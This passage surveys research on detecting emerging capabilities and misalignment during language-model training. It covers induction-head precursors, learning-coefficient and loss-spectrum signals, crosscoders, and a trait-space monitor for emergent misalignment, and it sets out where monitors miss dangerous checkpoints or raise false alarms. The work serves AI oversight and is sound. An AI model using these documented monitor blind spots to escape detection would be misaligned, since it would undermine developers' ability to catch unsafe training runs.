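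The circuit found in a finished model can also be the wrong explanation for the model's behavior early in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", which should continue with "Anna". Early in training, Pythia models tend to prefer the repeated name, "Tom". At step 2,000, the 160-million-weight model chose correctly only 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but it recovered soon afterwards. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout.

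In the finished model, one head suppresses the repeated name. At step 2,000, that head gave less than 1 percent of its attention to the repetition, while a group of other heads copied the repeated name into the prediction. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the copying heads' outputs with their average outputs on prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted toward the right answer. They also transplanted the mature suppressing head's weights into early checkpoints of three Pythia models. This alone recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement from the rest of training.

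A monitor based on the suppressing head would have detected almost nothing while the copying heads were driving the model's behavior. A behavioral test could also have misled a developer, because the score got worse shortly before the ability appeared.

### How far apart the checkpoints are

Even the best-known result relies partly on widely spaced snapshots. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models 200 times, about every 50 million tokens, but had only about 15 snapshots of each larger model, at intervals that doubled each time. For all but the two largest of these larger models, only one snapshot falls in the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Two changes could easily seem simultaneous on that schedule, and Olsson and colleagues call the evidence from large models weaker for this reason.

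Public checkpoints can also start too late. The earliest one Xu used for Pythia 1B comes after about 2 million tokens, but the earliest available ones come after 2 billion for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE. OLMoE already had induction heads by then, so nobody can tell from its public checkpoints whether the previous-token heads came first.

Dahiya and Blondin avoided the problem by using a separately trained copy of Pythia 160M with checkpoints every 50 steps around the period of interest. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, whereas the official model, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, scored lowest at step 2,000. Some of that difference may be variation between runs.

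A developer training its own model could run the repeated-sequence test every few dozen steps, because the test takes little computation and does not require saving a full checkpoint each time. These coarse intervals are therefore a weakness in the published evidence more than in the method.

### What a look back can establish

Analysis after training can show that a structure came first or refute a proposed order. Howe decided in advance that copying before the precursor in any family would count against the hypothesis, and no family showed it. Experiments that alter training can also show that the later behavior depends on the earlier structure, as the experiments with smeared keys and borrowed attention patterns did.

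Every public model in Howe's sweep learned to copy, so these models cannot show how often the previous-token head forms and copying never follows, which would make an alarm false. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires training models that cannot acquire the capability.

Developers also can't use a gap in a finished run to predict when the next change will come. Nanda and colleagues saw their measures change for thousands of epochs, but they say they have no general criterion for predicting when the transition will happen. Someone watching restricted loss at epoch 5,000 would have known that the circuit was developing, but not that test loss would drop after epoch 9,400.

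How well a measurement transfers to a new run depends on what it measures. Computing restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have computed it while that network was training. The previous-token score measures a function that any transformer might learn, so Howe could apply the same threshold to OLMo without first studying a finished OLMo model.

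## Warning signals that need no known circuit

For most of the capabilities that worry developers, nobody knows which circuit to look for. Researchers have proposed several warning signals for these cases. Some respond to any large change in how the network works. Others require the developer to name a capability or trait, but not to know the mechanism behind it.

### The local learning coefficient

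The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a model's current solution is. Lau and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behavior.

To define it, take weights at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks too, approximately as

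V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. For a model with a single weight w and a loss of w², the region is an interval whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near the bottom, λ is 1/4. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in N weights has a λ of N/2. Neural networks usually have lower values, because many combinations of weights can change with little effect on the loss. The LLC should rise if a model acquires a structure that requires more of its weights to have precise values.

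Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint's weights w* and take many small, noisy steps that favor low loss, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to w*. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the perturbed weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training samples, and β sets how strongly the steps favor low loss. The estimate is high when typical small changes to the weights make the model noticeably worse.

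Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, acknowledge that the method assumes w* is a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They also acknowledge that nobody can check the estimate because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, although they have some reason to think it ranks components in the right order. *From Global to Local* (2025) therefore tests sampling methods on deep linear networks, which are simple enough for the true value to be known. The method can also require a lot of compute, since the sampling can take many passes through the data to settle.

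In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. They divided training into five stages. The models first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer and interrupted sequences. Previous-token heads developed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, after which the models converged. According to Barez and colleagues, the estimated LLC changed when events like these occurred. This is encouraging because calculating the LLC requires no information about attention heads. But the researchers matched the changes to known events after training, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

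Wang and colleagues also measured the LLC of single attention heads in these models by perturbing one head's weights and holding all other weights fixed. Heads with the same function had similar LLC curves during training, so automatic clustering of the curves recovered the types of head. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as copying or matching brackets, ended with lower LLCs than heads that had memorized many common token sequences. A developer could therefore notice that a head was becoming specialized without deciding in advance what kind to look for. However, the clustering used curves from the whole run, and a developer partway through would have only the first part of each curve.

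The estimate can also use different text from the training mixture. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher value on code. When Wang and colleagues removed that head, the predictions that suffered most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which fits. In principle, a developer could run the same measurement on pathogen papers to find out which heads mattered for them. Barez and colleagues caution that the per-head method is expensive and that researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models. (Researchers have also used the LLC to choose training data, which a later section covers.)

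### Losses that move together

Another signal, which takes less compute, is how the losses on individual examples fluctuate. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer record the loss on each example in a fixed probe set at regular intervals during training. Over a sliding window of these records, they calculate a covariance matrix, which measures how the losses vary together. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of examples whose losses move together, and its eigenvalue measures how large that movement is.

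They track two statistics of the eigenvalues e₁, e₂, and so on:

spectral heat capacity = variance of the eigenvalues

participation ratio = (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ²

If there are four eigenvalues, all equal to 1, the losses fluctuate in four independent ways, the spectral heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the eigenvalues are instead 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is the same, but most of the fluctuation is along one pattern. The spectral heat capacity rises to 2.4 and the participation ratio falls to about 1.2.

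*early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post explaining the preprint, gives the reasoning. A new capability affects many examples at once, so training has to find a direction in weight space that changes all their losses. For a while the weights move back and forth along this direction without going far enough for the capability to work. Meanwhile, the losses should fluctuate together even though none has clearly fallen.

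The argument resembles one climate scientists use for tipping points. As a system approaches a second-order transition, its current state gradually loses stability. The forces that return it to that state weaken, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. In a first-order transition, the system jumps to a different state while the old one is still stable, and according to the post there is generally no early warning. The post describes some exceptions in neural networks, but a developer would not know in advance which kind of transition an unwanted capability would involve.

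Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment. The post reports that the spectral heat capacity worked as an early signal in essentially all of these settings without tuning, but it gives no lead times. In each case the researchers already knew a transition would occur and could compare the signal with its location, so these tests provide little information about false alarms.

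If no example in the probe set depends on the new capability, the losses will not reflect it. A small random sample was enough for the simple data in these experiments, but larger models would need a carefully chosen one, according to the post. A reader of the post asked how anyone could choose examples that cover every skill related to scheming. The reader also pointed out that a model learning a skill gradually might produce one dominant eigenvalue too, in which case the signal would not distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones.

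### Clusters in the representation

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, looks for the moment when a network's internal representations could first separate into clusters. A small probe model tries to describe the representations as a set of round clusters of equal width, without using any labels and without affecting the network's training. The probe has a precision β, which is one divided by the variance of a cluster. Yang shows mathematically that the clusters can separate once β exceeds a critical value:

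β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the representations in any direction)

When the ratio β/β_c is below 1, the cluster centers all settle at the same point. Above 1, that arrangement becomes unstable, and the centers can move apart along the direction in which the representations vary most.

The best-known figure for lead time is about eight epochs, from an image model that Yang trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. In one run, Yang removed a safeguard that stops the representations of different images from becoming alike. The ratio diverged from that of a healthy run at epoch 2, but accuracy didn't diverge until epoch 10. The damaged run ended at about 25 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for the healthy one.

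This is weak evidence that the ratio could serve as an alarm. Yang ran each condition with only one seed and chose the thresholds after seeing the results. In another run with a smaller batch size, the ratio also departed from the healthy run at epoch 2, but that model ended with about 70 percent accuracy, better than the healthy one. A developer who saw the ratio move at epoch 2 would have known that training had changed but not whether the change was bad.

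Yang also applied the method to grokking, using three seeds for each setting:

| Weight decay | Average step at which the ratio passed 1 | Average step at which the model generalized |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| 0 | 36 | never, within 50,000 steps |

When the model generalized, the ratio had passed 1 thousands of steps earlier. But it passed 1 equally early in the three runs that never generalized, so it would have been a false alarm for generalization in those runs. Yang interprets the crossing as the point at which a network becomes able to grok, and argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict roughly when it will. But the crossing came at almost the same step whatever the weight decay, so nearly all of that prediction comes from the weight decay.

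The method also has a problem with language models. In a middle layer of Pythia 160M, the representations vary about 380 times as much in one direction as they do on average. A probe attached to them therefore starts above the critical value and never visibly crosses it. Yang did observe a crossing while training a separate tool to extract features from Pythia, but Pythia itself was not learning at the time. (The next section covers a label-free probe that failed a confirmation test.)

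### The debate over general alarms

Signals like these are central to developmental interpretability, a research program that Hoogland and colleagues set out in 2023. It studies how structure forms in a network during training, focusing on phase transitions, which are relatively sudden changes in how the network works. Its working hypothesis is that enough of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in these transitions to make them a useful guide to the rest.

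The safety argument for detecting transitions is that earlier trends stop being a reliable guide when one occurs. Between transitions, a model changes slowly, so a developer who tests it regularly can see where it is heading. With a good detector, the developer would know when to run expensive evaluations and which part of the network to inspect, and might have time to stop the run.

The theory behind this, singular learning theory, describes what happens to an idealized statistical learner as it sees more data, but it does not directly describe how a particular set of weights moves from one training step to the next. Proponents conjecture that most sudden changes in training are transitions of the kind the theory describes, but researchers have checked this in detail only in toy models.

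Critics object that a general alarm would go off constantly and reveal little about what was forming. Some evidence supports them. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on one million individual tokens across five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points in different runs. A large model learns so many things that if even a small fraction of them arrive suddenly, a sensitive detector would be going off most of the time.

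Defenders reply that nobody yet knows how many transitions occur in the training of a large language model. They don't expect developers to be overwhelmed, because the big transitions should be the easiest to detect, as happened with induction heads, and the small ones should go unnoticed until the methods improve. But learning to modify a pathogen might involve only a small change relative to the whole network, and a detector that responds only to large changes would miss it. Some defenders accept that the transitions that matter for safety could all be this small.

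The critics are right if a developer relies on the alarm alone. It would be more useful as a prompt to investigate further, provided that the investigation took reasonably little time and compute and could identify what had changed. The spectral method partly helps with that identification, because Hennick and Corlouer find that the leading eigenvectors can be interpreted directly. A developer could read the examples whose losses were moving together and perhaps recognize what they had in common.

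### Comparing features across checkpoints

A crosscoder gives a more detailed account of what has changed. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features and describes each of a model's activations as a combination of a few of them. Separate dictionaries for two checkpoints would be hard to compare, so a crosscoder learns one dictionary for both. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, which shows how the feature contributes to that checkpoint's activations. If the two vectors are d₁ and d₂, then

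relative decoder norm = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the second. A feature equally strong in both has a value of 0.5.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses this approach to study how three models with about a billion weights each learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. The relative decoder norm covers every feature, including the many that have nothing to do with grammar, so the paper adds a second measure. This measure estimates how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if a feature were absent, and compares the size of that effect between checkpoints.

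In Pythia 1B, accuracy on the task rose from about 50 percent at 128 million tokens to more than 90 percent at 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included a detector for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", and one for the word "woman". By 4 billion there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students". Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs became important later, after accuracy had leveled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features worked in only one language, and later ones often worked in several.

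Bayazit and colleagues chose which checkpoints to compare by looking for jumps in accuracy and shifts in the activations. They already knew when the model had improved, so their study does not show that features give early warning. But the results suggest that a developer could investigate a warning by training a crosscoder on the checkpoints before and after it, picking out the features with a relative decoder norm near 1, and reading the passages that activate each one most strongly.

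For a model of this size, the computation would be cheap. Comparing two checkpoints took about six hours on one GPU, which would cost $12 at the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for Olmo 3. Reviewing the features by hand might be harder, since the dictionary has 16,384 of them. Bayazit and colleagues shortened the list by measuring effects on a task. That could fail for an unwanted capability the model does not yet have, because removing a half-formed feature might not change the model's answers. They also found features from very early checkpoints harder to interpret, and they covered only the middle layer.

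### Fine-tuning to reveal latent ability

If the developer knows which capability to look for, they can test for it more directly by fine-tuning a copy of a checkpoint on a few examples. If the model fails the task before fine-tuning and succeeds after very little of it, it was probably already close to learning the task.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to forecast when capabilities will emerge. As Barez and colleagues describe it, fine-tuning on a task allows the capability to emerge in weaker models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law. With this law, they could predict from small models alone whether the capability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

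A factor of four in compute could allow a forecast a quarter of the way through a run, because compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens when model size is fixed. In the Olmo 3 run, that would have been about a month before the end of initial pretraining. But the published result compares separate models and may not carry over to checkpoints from one run. A mid-run checkpoint is often weaker than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens, because the optimizer is still making large changes to the weights.

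The method requires a test for the capability and examples to train on, but no knowledge of the circuit. For hazardous knowledge, the developer would have to collect dangerous material, train copies of the model on it, and keep those copies secure. They would also have to use few enough examples, and test questions different enough from those examples, to be sure that fine-tuning was revealing an ability rather than teaching it. Even so, this is the only one of the six signals that gives a forecast far enough ahead to be useful in planning a run.

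### Monitoring traits during fine-tuning

The most thorough test of an internal monitor comes from fine-tuning, where runs are short enough for a team to do dozens of them. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect emergent misalignment from a model's activations, without generating and grading its answers at every checkpoint.

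They began with four models of 7 to 9 billion weights and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they extracted a direction much like a persona vector, using system prompts instead of stories to encourage or discourage the trait. Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted on earlier runs converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm when that rate exceeded 6 percent.

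On three datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five came from runs that later became dangerous, so these flags could count as early warnings. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with unrelated ones, such as humor and formality, the monitor missed 37 percent of the dangerous checkpoints. A version based on the training loss missed 47 percent.

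The alarm seldom came early. Among 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before misaligned answers passed 6 percent in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. For one model on one dataset, the average lead was 10 steps, or one checkpoint. The monitor therefore mostly detects misalignment as it happens, and its main advantage is that it uses fewer resources than grading the model's answers each time.

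The monitor also depends heavily on calibration. Without adjustment, the same kind of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. After Nghiem and colleagues refitted it with data from that model, it missed 16 percent. It failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It also missed 68 percent of dangerous checkpoints when they removed the harmful-advice datasets from the calibration data, along with the one other dataset that had made all four models misaligned. To build a similar monitor for pretraining, a developer would need earlier runs in which the unwanted trait had appeared, with measurements of when it did. Getting the directions would also be difficult, because Nghiem and colleagues took theirs from a finished assistant that could follow system prompts, and a model in the middle of pretraining usually can't.

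## Forecasting emergence and measuring false alarms

A developer deciding whether to pause a run needs to know roughly when a capability will emerge and how often the alarm that predicts it also goes off in runs where the capability never emerges. Most studies of early warning report neither. Howe, whose survey of public checkpoints appeared earlier, also trained more than a hundred small language models to measure both for one capability, copying repeated text.

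### What a forecast has to specify

Emergence needs a fixed definition. Howe first dated it to the point where a score reached half its maximum for that run, but dropped this rule after it failed twice. In one set of Pythia checkpoints, a single extreme value late in training raised the maximum and so shifted the date. A developer also couldn't use this rule during a run, because nobody knows the maximum until the run ends. Howe replaced it with an absolute criterion, the first time the score passes a value chosen in advance.

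The forecaster then sees the measurements up to the current step and may raise one alarm:

lead time = step of the event − step of the alarm

If the capability emerges before any alarm goes off, that counts as a miss, and a later alarm gives no lead time. Researchers have to set the alarm's threshold on one group of runs and test it on another, because almost any signal looks good if they choose the threshold after seeing the outcomes. A forecast also needs an interval around the predicted step and a record of coverage, which is how often such intervals contain the event.

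Counting false alarms requires runs in which the capability never forms. Some of these runs would have acquired it with more training, so an alarm in them is arguably correct. Others have learned the wrong structure and are stuck. The cleanest cases are blocked runs, which a researcher designs so that the capability cannot form.

### Thirty runs that differed only in their seeds

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. In this language, each token influenced the next, and passages recurred at varying distances so that a model could not predict a repetition from its position alone. The first design had allowed that shortcut. The thresholds came from the checkpoint survey. The event was a copying advantage of 2 nats, now required at two evaluations in a row, and the alarm was a previous-token score of 0.10, here measured in the first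 layer.

The models began copying between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, with a range of 825 to 1,125 steps. The median lead was about 15 percent of the time to emergence. Models whose alarms came early also tended to start copying early. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.977, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.911 to 0.995.

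A simple threshold on the training loss matched that correlation exactly. Howe chose the best threshold in hindsight, but the loss crossed it a median of only 50 steps before copying began, and in the worst case 25 steps afterwards. An alarm that went off at the moment of emergence would rank all the runs correctly but give no warning. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake. The copying score also rose a little before the jump, but the timing of that rise was unrelated to the timing of the jump (correlation −0.03).

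Howe used split conformal prediction to put intervals around the forecasts. This method uses the forecast errors on finished runs to set the width of the interval for new runs. With 15 finished runs and a target of 90 percent coverage, the standard formula uses the largest of the 15 errors. The forecast became the alarm step plus 975, give or take 150, and this interval contained the actual step in all 15 remaining runs.

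A developer who had seen these runs would expect a new one to start copying somewhere in a 1,750-step window, and the alarm narrows that window to 300 steps. That is a real gain, although the runs did not differ much. The slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, barely above the minimum spread of 1.3 that Howe had set beforehand.

Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new models trained under settings not used to develop it. All ten events fell inside the intervals when the model was wider and the text less repetitive, and nine of ten did when the table of token statistics was different. The median lead stayed close to 1,000 steps in both tests. These are Howe's strongest results, because the forecasts could have failed and Howe had no chance to adjust them.

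### Blocked runs and the trap language

The original experiment also included 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so learning to copy would not have helped the models. The other five used models with only one layer, which is too few for the ordinary induction circuit. None of the 15 runs set off the alarm.

Previous-token scores in the ten runs without repetition never exceeded 0.061, although Howe had expected these runs to cause trouble by forming a previous-token head anyway. In a language where each token depends only on the one before it, a model can predict the next token from the current one, and attending one position further back helps only if the text repeats.

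Howe designed a "trap" language in which attending to the previous token helps, because the next token depends on it as well as on the current one. This took three attempts, because one version was too hard to learn, so there was no pressure for the head to form, and another contained so much other structure that training ended before models learned to copy. For the version that worked, Howe predicted that the alarm would fail, and it did. It went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, although none of those models could learn to copy.

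The fix was to require both a high previous-token score and the early rise in the copying score at the same evaluation. Neither sign was reliable alone. The early rise set off brief premature alarms in two of the ten trap-language runs that learned to copy. The combined rule produced no false alarms in the ten blocked trap runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In all ten trap-language runs that learned to copy, the alarm came before copying, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The rule presumably works because the early rise shows that the model has begun to benefit from repetition, which a previous-token head built for another purpose would not produce.

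Ordinary text resembles the trap language more than the original one. The next word of an English sentence depends on more than the last word, so previous-token heads have many uses besides copying. Many components that a dangerous skill would require probably have other uses too. A developer who treated the appearance of such a component as the alarm would be using the same rule that failed all ten times.

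### What zero false alarms can show

Howe reports no false alarms across 33 blocked runs when each language is scored with a suitable rule. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Blocked runs, none with a false alarm | Highest compatible rate |
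|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 33 | 9% |

Even with the full set, the false alarm rate could therefore be as high as roughly one run in eleven. The first two blind tests had only three blocked runs each, so they provide very little evidence by themselves. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 blocked runs without a false alarm.

The figure of 33 also pools results from different rules. For the combined rule, the one a developer would want, Howe gives explicit results on two sets of ten. Zero false alarms in 20 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14 percent.

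A bigger problem is that these limits apply only to runs like the ones tested. Before the trap language, the simple alarm had raised no false alarms in 21 blocked runs, which would have implied a false-alarm rate of at most 13 percent. In the trap language the rate was 100 percent. The calculation was correct, but the new runs came from a different population, so ten blocked runs designed to fool the alarm are a better test than a hundred easy ones.

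Whether a 9 percent false-alarm rate would be tolerable depends partly on how rare the capability is. Suppose the capability emerges in 5 out of 100 runs and the alarm catches all five. The alarm would also go off in about 9 of the other 95 runs, so most alarms would be false.

The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work that forecast which passages a model would memorize and argued for catching as many as possible. In that setting, a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used for a trial run. In the middle of a large run, a false alarm could stop expensive training for no reason, and monitoring many capabilities at once would make false alarms more frequent.

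### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The delay of 975 steps held in two blind tests, and Howe then investigated why. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed delay had held only because the earlier changes happened to leave the pace of learning about the same.

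The delay turned out to be a fairly stable fraction of the time to emergence. Across 80 runs in both languages, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the way to the event, and half of the runs fell between 0.825 and 0.865. Turned around, this gives

step of the event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

Howe found this pattern after the fact, so it needed a separate test. Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, then trained models at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

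The new rule is more general but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the spread of the original 30 runs. The interval covers essentially the full range seen in the 80 earlier runs, so covering all five of the later runs was not a very demanding test. Better evidence for the rule is that the five multipliers were all close to 1.19.

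If the same proportion held in a large model, capabilities that emerge later would come with more warning. In a 44-day pretraining run, an alarm on day 20 would point to emergence around day 24, with an interval from day 22 to day 27. An alarm one hour into the run would give about 11 minutes of warning. Nobody has tested this at such a scale or knows why the fraction is about 0.84. Howe hypothesizes that copying competes with other things the model could be learning, and that this competition stretches the whole process in proportion.

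### The forecasts that failed

Before working with the language models, Howe practiced on 466 grokking runs, using transformers that learned modular arithmetic and simpler networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. Interventions in some runs changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to 100.

For the digit networks, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, or 60 percent of the delay before grokking, with no false alarms in the stuck runs. It stopped giving useful warning on runs with an intervention, because it had kept false alarms down by checking properties such as the overall size of the weights, which the interventions changed. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still worked on the altered runs, with leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was more prone to false alarms on runs that only looked promising.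 An intervention may therefore disable the monitor that a developer was relying on to check its effect.

Howe could recover much of the lead by pairing the simpler probe with a range of weight sizes that earlier experiments had shown to permit grokking, but this required understanding the mechanism. Thresholds fitted to either type of task did not work on the other. On the arithmetic task, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate within 5 percent, because the stuck runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before grokking.

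The most striking failure was a label-free probe that looked for changes in the spectrum of a network's representations. In the first round of validation, it gave a lead of 34,200 steps. Howe then wrote down the criteria for confirmation and trained new runs. The probe raised false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure, and within individual runs it had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than the approach of grokking. Without blocked runs and a frozen threshold, it would have looked like the best early warning in the project. Hennick and Corlouer's spectral signals are different and may fare better.

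### Forecasting from the settings alone

A developer can estimate the date of some changes before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models, including six from the Pythia family. If each batch contains B sequences of C tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

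updates. Doubling the batch size brings the heads forward by about 23 percent in updates, but the model then needs about 55 percent more tokens to reach that point. Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, and the models varied enormously in both. When Aoyama and colleagues predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation. For Pythia's settings it gives about 0.86 billion tokens, but Howe found the induction score still close to zero at 1.07 billion. The formula also has no term for the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the models they trained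 themselves, but in Howe's experiments changing it shifted the timing considerably.

They also studied whether the heads form at all. Two properties of the text mattered most. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the model's context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models trained on text with controlled statistics, the boundary was roughly

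reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or more but not when it was 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, however often tokens recurred. In ordinary text, models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer did not develop them. Researchers could use a formula like this to estimate how much of a pattern to remove when building blocked runs. They could also make the blocked runs harder to tell apart from normal ones by staying just below the boundary.

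These formulas give the same forecast for two runs with the same settings, so they cannot explain why emergence comes earlier with one seed than with another. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the emergence point was about 2 to 16 percent, depending on the configuration. A developer could use a formula to decide when to start measuring closely, then update the estimate with data from the run.

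### How much the seed matters

The seed usually matters little for broad abilities. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose at similar points in training across seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, which had spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy.

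van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early signs of those two failures. They summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The failing runs departed from the normal sequence of states long before their accuracy suffered. That looks like a warning signal, but when the researchers tried to predict a run's final accuracy from its early checkpoints, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable answer. Nearly all of the computing budget would have gone by then.

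Narrower abilities depend far more on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of the same five sizes, again with ten seeds each. They gave each model a single prompt, such as a string of digits followed by most of the same string, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models succeeded on this copying task, but at widely varying steps. At smaller sizes, some seeds never succeeded.

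The jump in performance coincided with new attention patterns. When Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, the earlier model gained most of the missing performance. This links the timing of the ability to something measurable, although they found the patterns by working backward from the jump.

Part of the contrast with van der Wal and colleagues comes from averaging, which smooths benchmark scores as it does the loss curve. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that models begin to succeed at different times even on prompts that test the same skill. Their larger models also succeeded earlier on average, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that size did not affect when induction heads form. The two results are compatible if the heads form at the same point in training regardless of size,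 but smaller models take longer to use them well enough to succeed on a given prompt. Forecasting when a circuit will form therefore may not predict when a model will perform a particular task.

Chance can also decide whether an ability appears by the end of training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, at many model sizes, models trained on addition split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups when tested on longer problems than they had seen. A researcher could make progress across sizes look smooth or abrupt by choosing which random seeds to compare. In such cases, a forecast should give the probability that the ability will appear. The seeds that fail would also be useful as negative runs. They are more realistic than blocked runs because they saw ordinary training data, though some might have succeeded with longer training.

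Measuring the right component during a training run makes it partly predictable when a capability will emerge, at least for copying in very small models, even though the timing looks random from the settings alone. Howe's forecasts are therefore a counterexample to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a blog post about the work of Baherwani and colleagues, which concludes that nobody can predict exactly when a capability will show up in a single run.

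### How far the result reaches

Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, judge that forecasting "remains underdeveloped" for broader capability transitions that matter to safety, and that early-warning signals need to be tested on forecasts made in advance before anyone can rely on them. Howe's work passed such a test, but it doesn't overturn their judgment, because copying repeated text is the best understood capability in the field, and the controlled experiments used two-layer models and artificial languages.

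The result also comes from a single author working with one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before generating the data, which makes it harder to change them unnoticed, but no outside registry held them. The long list of failed predictions is a good reason to trust the successful ones, but no independent replication has come to light as of early December 2026. A replication would be easy, since the models are tiny and the code is public.

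The closest independent evidence comes from Xu, who measured the number of different directions in which each head's output varied across 2,000 test sequences. For every final induction head sampled in three models with about a billion active weights each, this number was already elevated by the time the head first qualified as an induction head. This is a second internal signal for the same capability, in larger models trained on real text. But Xu started from heads known to have become induction heads, so the result gives no false-alarm rate, and the checkpoints were too far apart to give a precise lead time.

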